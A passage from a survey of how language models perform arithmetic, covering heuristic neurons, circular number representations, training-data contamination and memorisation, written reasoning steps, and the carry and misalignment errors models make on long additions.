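Many of these neurons respond to a property of the answer and directly raise the logits of numbers with that property. Others respond to one of the input numbers and seem to pass information on to later layers. For example, a neuron in layer 16 responds to sums of small numbers, but the tokens whose logits it raises most include 922, 169 and 322.

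A program labeled the neurons. If a rule covered 1,000 problems, for example, the program took the 1,000 problems that activated a neuron most and gave the neuron that rule's label if the rule covered at least 60% of them. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91% received at least one label.

That threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. About half of all sums are even, so a neuron that responded at random would score about 50% on the rule "the answer is even". It would score only 20% on the rule "the answer leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 5". Labels for broad rules are therefore weaker evidence of what a neuron does. The labels also overlap. The top ten tokens for one neuron in layer 31 are the numbers from 250 to 259, and that neuron has labels for two range rules and a digit pattern.

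Naganna and colleagues repeated the sorting in 2026 on neurons that Llama-3-8B uses in several formats. For additions written in digits, these neurons received 2,304 labels. Of these, 808 were for digit patterns in the answer, 596 for its remainders and 387 for its range. The answer was described by 79% of the labels, and the numbers being added by 21%. A neuron can respond to the answer only if it, or an earlier part of the network, has combined the two numbers.

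### How partial rules produce 158

For 226 - 68, the paper documents the neuron for answers between 150 and 180. The other rules in this example are illustrative, but the researchers found rules of the same types. If the answer is between 150 and 180, is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 158, 168 or 178. Adding a second range rule, for answers from 130 to 160, leaves only 158.

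A network doesn't eliminate candidates in this way, however. Each active neuron raises the logits of all the numbers that fit its rule, and the number with the highest total wins. If every rule adds one point, the leading candidates score as follows:

| Answer | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
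| 178 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With only these four rules, the model needs all of them. Without the rule for even answers, for instance, 153 would tie with 158.

Two more rules, one for answers that end in 8 and one for answers from 150 to 160, would be logically redundant, because an even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 always ends in 8, and the two ranges already overlap only between 150 and 160. But with these rules added, 158 scores 6 and no other number scores more than 4, so the model can lose any one of the six rules and still answer 158.

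### What happens when rules are missing

Nikankin and colleagues tested this idea by removing rules from Llama-3-8B. For each rule, such as "the first number is even", they set all the neurons labeled with that rule to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. On the covered problems, average accuracy fell from 95% to 66%. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the other problems.

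This partial fall in accuracy is the best evidence that overlapping rules make the model robust. Accuracy on the covered problems would have collapsed if every rule were as essential as in the four-rule example, and it would have fallen no more than on the other problems if the labels were unrelated to what the neurons do.

In another experiment, the researchers identified the rules that cover each problem and removed neurons from several of those rules at once. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons from rules that don't cover the problem. The model can therefore do without one of the rules that cover a problem, but not without most of them.

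Part of the 66% may have a different explanation, though. Some neurons don't respond to problems that their rule should cover. Removing a neuron labelled "the first number is even" does no harm on 226 - 68 if the neuron wasn't active on that problem, whether or not other rules overlap with it. The researchers mention both explanations but do not measure how much each contributes.

As with redundant copies, a model that still answers correctly after neurons are removed may fail when the problem changes. Replacing 226 - 68 with 431 - 57 activates a largely different set of rules. Overlapping rules would explain the model's success on both problems only if each set gives enough support to the right answer. Testing this would require measuring that support on a new problem and using it to predict whether the model will solve it.

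### Problems with more rules and wrong answers

Llama-3-8B solves 97% of the additions in this range, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered that the model might fail because too few rules cover a problem, or because the rules that cover it give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong.

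On average, more heuristic neurons matched the problems that the model got wrong than those it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. But the neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong. The researchers conclude that the rules usually fail because they promote the right answer too weakly.

Coverage is a poor measure of robustness because a problem can match many neurons that are barely active or add little to the right logit. Total support for the right answer is a better measure, but it omits support for other answers. If the rules strongly supported the right answer, 158, but supported 168 even more, the model would answer 168. The right answer's lead over the next candidate would probably predict errors better. Total support differs only slightly between two groups of 50, so it can't reliably predict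 which individual problems will fail.

### Rules that accumulate during training

The small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition first memorised their training problems and much later switched to a general rule. A language model might similarly switch from some other method to heuristics, or from heuristics to another method. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a switch in Pythia-6.9B, which has published copies from many points in its training. They examined the model every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

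Some of the final heuristic neurons were already present at training step 23,000, with the same labels, and more appeared steadily after that, with no sign of a switch. Each copy also had heuristic neurons that later disappeared, but these mattered less. On average, the neurons that survived to the end accounted for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at the time.

The researchers also repeated the removal experiment on each copy, with 50 correctly solved problems per operator. Removing the 25 most relevant heuristic neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training, so even early on, the model had no other method that could take over.

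The main weakness of this study is its model, Pythia-6.9B, which at the end of its training solved only 30% of these additions, 27% of the multiplications and 4% of the subtractions. It solved 75% of the divisions, but half of those have the answer 0. The study therefore describes how a weak model reaches its relatively few correct answers. A much better model might go through a switch that Pythia never reached.

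### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Evidence also comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, its developer, traced how it adds 36 and 59 without writing out intermediate steps. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network's units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons because only a few are active at a time. They then mapped how the features influence one another on this problem.

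They found two parallel paths, which Baeumel and colleagues describe as a dual-pathway mechanism:

1. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the other path, features for a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates features for sums that end in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the rough estimate already puts the sum in the nineties. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the usual school method, including the carry.

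They tested the paths by suppressing individual features. Without the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9, and its estimate of the sum's size changed little. This pattern didn't always hold. Without the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside ordinary sums, for example when the model has to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A partial rule that covers only the last digit can thus apply to many kinds of text.

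Simple algebra explains why a network may need such intermediate pieces. Suppose a neuron adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active when the total is above zero:

input(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c

It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

Suppose a neuron adds one contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total is positive. To detect sums of exactly 5, it must have positive totals for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive too, and the neuron will also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. It can't recognise the exact sum in one step, but later neurons can combine several such imprecise responses. Neurons in Llama models multiply two totals of this kind, so the restriction does not strictly apply to them.

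Features are parts of the imitation, which only approximates the model. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an outside test of the method on the small model GPT-2. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier researchers had found neurons for this task whose effect depends on the starting year. Goodfire found features that favour large numbers and others for odd and even numbers, but one of the most influential features favoured 62 even when the war began in 1790. The method may therefore divide a calculation differently from the model, so the suppression experiments are better evidence for the two paths than the map is.

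### Ranges as slow waves, remainders as fast ones

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku look much like the long and short periods of the helix. The heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B could be parts of the same scheme. If a neuron's input follows a wave with a period of 2 that peaks at even sums, and the neuron is active only near the peaks, it will look like a rule for even answers. A wave with a period of 5 can produce a rule for one remainder after division by 5 in the same way.

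Range rules correspond to slower waves. Take a wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 165:

cos(2π(x − 165)/100)

At 150 and 180, which are 15 away from the peak, the cosine's value is cos(54°) = 0.59. A neuron that activates above 0.59 therefore responds to every answer from 150 to 180. It also responds to answers from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, unless another input, such as the line in the helix, keeps it inactive there.

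Waves of this kind fit the most important neurons in GPT-J fairly well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model could use the Clock alongside other methods. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role when models add numbers, but regard them as only part of a larger collection of partial rules.

Heuristic neurons might also be fragments of digit-by-digit addition. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the neurons in Llama-3-8B that are most sensitive to a particular digit position. A neuron for even answers belonged to the units group, and one for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, as expected if the rules were parts of an organised procedure. They examined only the top 20 neurons per group in each layer and judged the patterns by eye, so they present the result as preliminary.

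Some heuristic neurons don't fit the circles well. Feucht and colleagues found periods from 2 to 100 in Llama-3.1-8B, all of which divide 100. But Nikankin and colleagues matched some neurons to rules about remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. Their neuron for multiples of 8 responds most to ten numbers that are all multiples of 16, including 192, 384 and 576. A rule for a digit pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, needs at least two waves at once. These neurons suggest that the bag of heuristics contains more than waves, though the paper doesn't show how much each contributes to accuracy.

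The two accounts also rest on different problems, even where they concern the same model. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5% accuracy for GPT-J on sums of numbers up to 99, using extra instructions because a bare "a + b =" worked much worse. Nikankin and colleagues measured only 23% on bare problems with numbers up to 300. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to smaller numbers need not extend to 226. The model may well add small numbers by a fairly general rule and rely on a looser collection of rules for larger ones.

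### Computing the sum or reading it out

The position of the heuristic neurons suggests another way to reconcile the accounts. Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B for the directions that represent each input and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing the representation of the month in a question with that of another month almost always produced the answer for the new month. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but replacing the representation of the answer now worked. The same happened with ordinary sums. This is further evidence that the addition happens mainly in layer 18.

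In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues found that a probe could first read the answer with more than 50% accuracy at layer 19. The neuron for differences from 150 to 180 is in layer 24, so the answer may already be in the residual stream by that point, and the neuron may only help turn it into the token 158. If so, removing such neurons would ruin the model's answers however it had computed them, so the removal experiments show that the model needs these neurons but not that they do the subtraction.

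This division of labour would also explain why four-fifths of the labels in the repeated sorting describe the answer. The evidence is still indirect, because Feucht and colleagues studied addition rather than subtraction and used numbers no larger than 100. The later layers also appear to use information other than the circles, some of which may come from partial rules that work directly on the original numbers.

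### Predictions that would separate the accounts

GPT-J's most common errors are off by 10, but they don't show whether the model uses circles or a bag of heuristics, because either could produce them. A bag of heuristics would do so if its remainder rules were stronger than its range rules, since 168 and 158 have the same last digit.

These tests would be more informative:

| Test | If a general rule on circles does the work | If independent partial rules do the work |
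|---|---|---|
| Change the sum in layer 18 and leave the rest of the activity unchanged | Later neurons respond to the new sum | Some later neurons still favour the old answer |
| Remove the neurons for remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls on the problems they cover |
| Remove the neurons for one remainder on division by 5 | Answers with other remainders suffer too | Mostly answers with that remainder suffer |
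| Compare new problems with numbers that the model represents equally well | Accuracy is similar throughout | Accuracy varies with the support from matching rules |

In the test with one remainder, the difference arises because a wave has troughs as well as peaks, so a neuron that follows a wave can help lower the logits of wrong answers. A simple rule contributes nothing to problems outside its pattern. The smaller losses on uncovered problems in Llama-3-8B favour partial rules on this point. But a network with many neurons tuned to different parts of the same wave could produce a similar result, so the removal experiment would have to track how each logit changes as well as whether the final answer is right.

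*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) offers a way to make such comparisons fair. It defines the correct rule and the competing heuristics from the task itself, before looking at any neurons, and then measures how well each explanation predicts the model's answers and the effects of interventions. For arithmetic, the same approach would mean writing down a circular rule and a set of partial rules in advance and testing both on the same new problems. This would also avoid a bias in the search for heuristic neurons, which began with patterns that people could recognise.

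## The view that training exposure explains the robustness

A model may do well on arithmetic because its training text contained so much of it. On this view, the training text determines which problems the model can solve, and it matters little whether the network stores what it learned as circles or as partial rules. When a problem is changed, the model should still solve it if the new numbers and wording are familiar from training, and fail otherwise.

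Researchers have made three separate claims about training exposure: that models do better on numbers that are common in their training text, that the test problems were already in that text, and that models have learned reusable procedures from many similar documents. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Memorising a test only makes a model look robust, but it may become robust by learning a procedure from thousands of examples.

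### Common numbers and rare ones

The classic evidence on number frequency comes from *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, in which Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J and two smaller models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. They counted how often each whole number occurs in the Pile, then asked the models to add and multiply pairs of numbers, one below 100 and the other from 1 to 50, usually after showing them a few solved examples.

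The researchers measured the gap between GPT-J's accuracy on the most common 10% of first numbers and its accuracy on the rarest 10%. With two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points, and 88.2% of the addition problems right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gaps grew to 89.9 and 21.9 points when the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number and the correct answer occur within five words of each other. Even the rare numbers in this test occur millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J had seen all of them often.

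GPT-J is also the model in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix, so a circular representation evidently doesn't make a model equally accurate on all numbers, even in addition.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply, so some of the gap may come from difficulty. Another of their tasks suggests that frequency matters less when the rule is very simple. To convert decades to years, a model only has to append a zero, and with 16 examples GPT-J solved every problem, which left no gap. When converting years to months, it reached 56.7%, with a gap of 58.7 points.

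In a later study, *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) looked for frequency effects in the Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile. They counted how often related phrases from a problem and its solution occur in the same document. These models solve fewer than 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, so the researchers measured how closely the models' written solutions resembled the correct ones. The resemblance increased with the phrase counts, most clearly in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers attribute larger models' gains on word problems mainly to generalisation, and they found the strongest dependence on frequency in factual questions.

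*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tests newer models on a different skill, assigning probabilities in situations such as drawing a marble from 50 blue and 84 red ones. When one number was much more common in text than the other, models with only general pretraining gave worse probabilities, but models also trained on instructions gave better ones. Neither study repeated the multiplication test, so the gap of more than 70 points has been shown only in one fairly weak model.

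A number's frequency in the training data could affect arithmetic if models represent rare numbers less precisely. But the probe of Kadlčík and colleagues decoded four numbers incorrectly in Llama 3 1B, and two of them were 0 and 4, which are common.

### A new test written by people

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can give a model a high test score even if the model would fail on new problems of the same kind. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

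The comparison is valid only if the two sets are equally hard. When people saw four old problems and a new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15-minute sessions, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Among the models of mid-2024, the drop on the new problems depended on the family:

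| Drop from GSM8K to GSM1k | Model families |
|---|---|
| In almost every version | Phi, and Mistral apart from Mistral Large |
| Similar but weaker pattern | Yi, Xwin, Gemma, CodeLlama |
| Little or none | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral Large |

The largest drops were about 8 points. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Exposure to GSM8K therefore inflated some scores but did not account for most of what these models could do.

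Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral's developers kept test problems out of the training data for only their largest model. They think it more likely that Mistral Large was also exposed to GSM8K in training but had become good enough to solve new problems just as well.

Contamination doesn't fully explain the drops either. If it did, the models with the largest drops should assign the highest probability to the text of GSM8K, but the correlation between the two was only moderate (0.36). The Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, showed hardly any drop. One version of Mistral had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Developers may have trained such models on very similar problems, or chosen which version to release by its GSM8K score.

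### Completing problems from memory

For one family, Qwen2.5, there is much more direct evidence of contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics benchmarks and checked how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
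| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME is held yearly, and the 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5 was released. The contrast between the two years is hard to explain by the model's skill alone at guessing how a problem will end. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but 2% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems.

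To test the models on problems they couldn't have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random calculations of 1 to 20 steps, combining whole numbers from 0 to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes. The Qwen2.5 models were highly accurate on single steps, and their accuracy declined gradually as the calculations got longer. One would expect this gradual decline from a model that actually calculates and sometimes makes mistakes. For example, if each step had a 95% chance of being correct, a ten-step calculation would be correct about 60% of the time.

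The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues explain that the training method tends to strengthen answers to which the model already gives a high probability, including memorised ones. On the random calculations, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. With correct rewards, the model did better than the best of 16 attempts from before the training, while Llama 3.1 8B did not. Qwen2.5 had thus memorised much of a benchmark, but it was also better at calculation than Llama.

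### Procedures learned from many documents

Exposure could also teach a model how to solve a type of problem. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents behind the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. They applied the method to 5 million documents, with 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions included two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, which the models solved in written steps.

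If a model recalls each answer separately, different training documents should influence different calculations, but if it has learned a procedure, the same documents should influence all calculations of one type. Ruis and colleagues found this shared influence in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task. For factual questions, documents that influenced one answer usually didn't influence another. Shared influence was also mostly absent for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

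They also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the mathematical questions. For 13 of the 20 two-step calculations, the researchers found answers to individual steps in a sample of less influential documents, so the answers were not simply missing from the data. The influential documents often showed how to do a calculation. For instance, code or formulas for the slope of a line appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

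The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training data, so documents with the exact answers may have been elsewhere in the data. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but cannot rule it out. Influence functions also estimate each document's effect on the probability of the whole written solution, and some of the shared influence came from how the steps were laid out. Retraining a model without the influential documents would provide stronger evidence, but Ruis and colleagues did this only on a small scale, for fine-tuning data.

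These results favour exposure to methods over exposure to answers as the explanation for the robustness. They also suggest why changing 226 - 68 to 431 - 57 may barely affect performance, since the documents that taught subtraction would help with both problems.

### Removing weights linked to memorisation

Another question is whether arithmetic depends on the same weights as memorised text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) separates weights by how widely the model uses them. The method uses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss has high curvature in a given direction if a small change to the weights in that direction raises it sharply. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high in directions that many texts depend on and low in directions that matter for only a few passages.

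The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from three MLP layers of OLMo 2 7B. They then compared the edited model with the original:

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

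Editing damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, sometimes in very specific ways. On a word problem that required adding 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues leave two explanations open. The model may have memorised some sums, or it may calculate them with precise weights that it uses for little else. The second explanation is plausible because the edit was made in layers 23 to 25. In the similarly sized Llama-3-8B, layers that late seem to help turn an existing answer into a token. If OLMo 2 7B works in a similar way, the edit may have damaged that last stage.

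The edit also impaired arithmetic far less than recitation, but this doesn't prove that the model calculates. Performance on factual questions hardly fell for the most common types of fact, but fell by up to 78% for the rarest. The edit could likewise have spared memorised sums if they were common enough in the training data. Comparing the edited model's accuracy on sums of common and rare numbers would help to distinguish calculation from memorisation.

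### Training data can build a general circuit

Every circuit in a language model comes from training, which is the strongest objection to treating exposure as a rival explanation. Nanda and colleagues, for example, trained small networks on part of a set of sums, and the networks learned a rule that solved nearly all the rest. Exposure explains why these networks learned to add, but not how they add numbers they have never seen together, which the circuit explains.

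Newer experiments show the same in networks that also learn from ordinary text. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), language models with 53 million parameters trained on text that was 7% arithmetic and reached 90% accuracy on problems kept out of the training data after a median of 205 million tokens. When numbers were split into single digits, 31 million tokens were enough. The amount of arithmetic a model needs therefore depends heavily on how numbers are represented in its input. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on the output of simple algorithms creates structures in a network that help it learn other algorithmic tasks.

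The exposure explanation is also compatible with a circuit that works in several formats. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found similar circuits for digits and number words in five open models, all presumably trained on plenty of both.

### More sums than a model could store

Exposure to individual answers cannot explain success on long numbers. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so there are 900,000 × 900,000 = 810 billion ways to add two of them. To memorize them all, a model with 7 billion parameters would have to store more than 100 sums per parameter. There are 81 trillion ways to add two seven-digit numbers, so most of these sums could not have appeared even once in the largest training set in the Qwen family, which Wu and colleagues put at 36 trillion tokens.

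Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested such additions on Olmo 3 7B. He searched for the exact test problems in the 2.6 million public records used for its post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant:

| Digits per number | Possible additions | Test problems found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 76 of 98 | 100% |
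| 4 | 81 million | 1 of 98 | 82% |
| 6 | 810 billion | 0 of 98 | 70% |

The accuracies are for the final model, average over problems with different lengths of carry chain, and exclude responses that never finished. They also combine direct answers with answers after written steps, so they don't show what the model can do in a single pass. Dalton did not search the much larger pretraining data, but few of the random six-digit problems are likely to be there, given the number of possible additions.

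A model could still memorise the pieces of a long addition. There are only 100 pairs of single digits, or a million pairs of three-digit groups if the model reads numbers that way. But the model would also need a way to line up the pieces and carry between them, which stored answers don't provide.

This argument doesn't apply to the small numbers used in most circuit studies. Operands up to 300 give only about 90,000 pairs for each operator, and a model with billions of parameters could store all the answers. For these problems, the evidence against a stored table has to come from inside the model, such as neurons that respond to whole ranges of answers.

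Familiarity with the format may matter more than familiarity with particular numbers. The final Olmo model solved 85.9% of Dalton's problems in the usual notation, but only 56.3% when vertical bars separated the digits and 56.9% when it had to write the answer from right to left. The problems differed between these tests, and the bars change how the model receives the numbers. But writing the units first should make carrying easier, so unfamiliarity is a likely cause of at least the drop in the right-to-left test.

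## The view that written steps and tools do the work

The explanations based on circles, partial rules and training exposure all concern what a network can do by itself, usually in a single pass. But on hard problems, today's models usually write out intermediate steps, often in hidden reasoning before the answer, or write a short program and let a computer run it. On this view, a model stays correct on long calculations and word problems because it splits them into pieces that a single pass can handle. A circuit for one pass would then explain how the model handles each piece, but not how it solves the whole problem.

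Multiplication shows how much the steps can matter. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that with reasoning switched off, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) switched reasoning on and gave three newer frontier models 120 multiplications each, some with 20-digit numbers. None of the models made an error. Improvements between the two sets of models are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

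### Why the leading digit is hard

A model that writes an answer from left to right must work out the carries before it writes the first digit. In 147 + 255 = 402, for example, the ones add up to 12 and carry 1 to the tens, which then add up to 10 and carry 1 to the hundreds, so the answer starts with 4 instead of 3. The model must account for borrows in the same way, as in 226 − 68.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look only one digit ahead. This is usually enough, because only a pair of digits that adds up to 9 leaves the carry uncertain, as in the rule that Quirke and colleagues found in their small networks. The 4 and 5 in 147 + 255 are such a pair, and a model that looks no further has to guess. The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers digit by digit, with 100 problems of each type. The table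 gives the accuracy on the first digit of the answer:

| Tens digits add up to | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| 9, without a carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

The models fail where the hypothesis predicts, but less often than it predicts. Both score above the 50% that guessing would give in the last two rows, so they must have some information about the units. The paper also predicts an overall accuracy of 97.4% on the first digit, close to what the models achieved, but it treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. The most common sum is 9, which comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs. The prediction should therefore be about 95%, and Gemma exceeded that with 97.1%.

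Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token and solved these problems reliably. On six-digit sums, which take two tokens, its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds into the first token, as in 111,382 + 111,634. All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may take more digits into account when predicting a carry.

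Written steps remove the difficulty because they let a model start with the units and write down each carry. They may also stop small errors from building up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) point out in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that a model must pick one token each time it writes, which discards slight inaccuracies in its internal activity.

Still, the architecture doesn't require a model to write steps. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote new weights directly into two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The altered models added numbers of up to 30 digits, giving only the answer, and made no errors on 100 test problems per length. When the researchers instead trained an add-on to the larger model on the same practice material, its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. A small language model can evidently look far enough ahead to add long numbers without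 written steps, but training doesn't usually produce the weights needed.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

The most detailed study of errors on long sums is *AI-rithmetic*, from Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026). They gave models the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Each model was tested on 10,000 sums, with 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without code, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

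Two kinds of error account for most of the failures. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways by one or more places. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

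In a close-carry error, the model gets a borderline carry wrong. The researchers find the first wrong digit from the left and total the column to its right, including any carry into that column. The error is a close-carry error if the digit is 1 too low and the column totals 10, or if the digit is 1 too high and the column totals 9. Answering 302 to 147 + 255 is an example of the first case, and answering 498 to 256 + 142 is an example of the second.

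Close-carry errors and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. A close-carry error tends to leave most of the answer correct, whereas a misalignment usually makes nearly all of it wrong.

GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was divisible by three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a 51-digit number gives 17 full groups, while a 50-digit number leaves a group of two at the end. These shorter groups probably make it harder to line up the digits. Claude Opus 4.1, which also seems to use three-digit groups, most often misaligned numbers by three places, while the Gemini models, which use single-digit tokens, most often misaligned them by one. Models with single-digit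 tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help if they are all the same length.

These categories describe the answers rather than the process behind them. A model could answer 302 because it answered directly with limited lookahead or because it made a mistake in hidden reasoning. Bie and colleagues do not report how much hidden reasoning the models used.

### How errors add up

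Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves a sum with n close carries with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02, a model gets 82% (0.98¹⁰) of sums with ten close carries right, but only 36% (0.98⁵⁰) of sums with fifty.

A random 50-digit sum should contain about nine or ten close carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 9 add up to 8, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10. A column in a long sum receives a carry about half the time, so it totals 9 with probability ½ × 10% + ½ × 9% = 9.5%, and it totals 10 with the same probability. About 19% of columns are therefore close carries. Bie and colleagues give a figure of about 20%. A random sum would need about 260 digits to contain about fifty close carries.

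In roughly half of these columns, the two digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on columns further to the right. In the others, they add up to 8 or 10, and looking one digit ahead would be enough to determine the carry. Counting errors separately for each group would show how much of the problem comes from limited lookahead.

To test whether the errors are independent, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and recorded how many of these each model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the probability of exactly i successes before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ, where p is the probability of an error at each close carry. This formula matched the results for Gemma 3 27B very well. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicts.

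Raju and Netrapalli reject a formula of this type, with a fixed chance of error for each digit of the answer. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning on, and found that it fits the data poorly. They propose that small errors in attention accumulate over the whole text until they cross a threshold. In one simple case, their formula for the accuracy on numbers with c digits becomes

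accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)),

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. If both formulas give 82% at 50 digits, they differ widely at other lengths:

| Digits | Close carries | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 90% | 99.9% |
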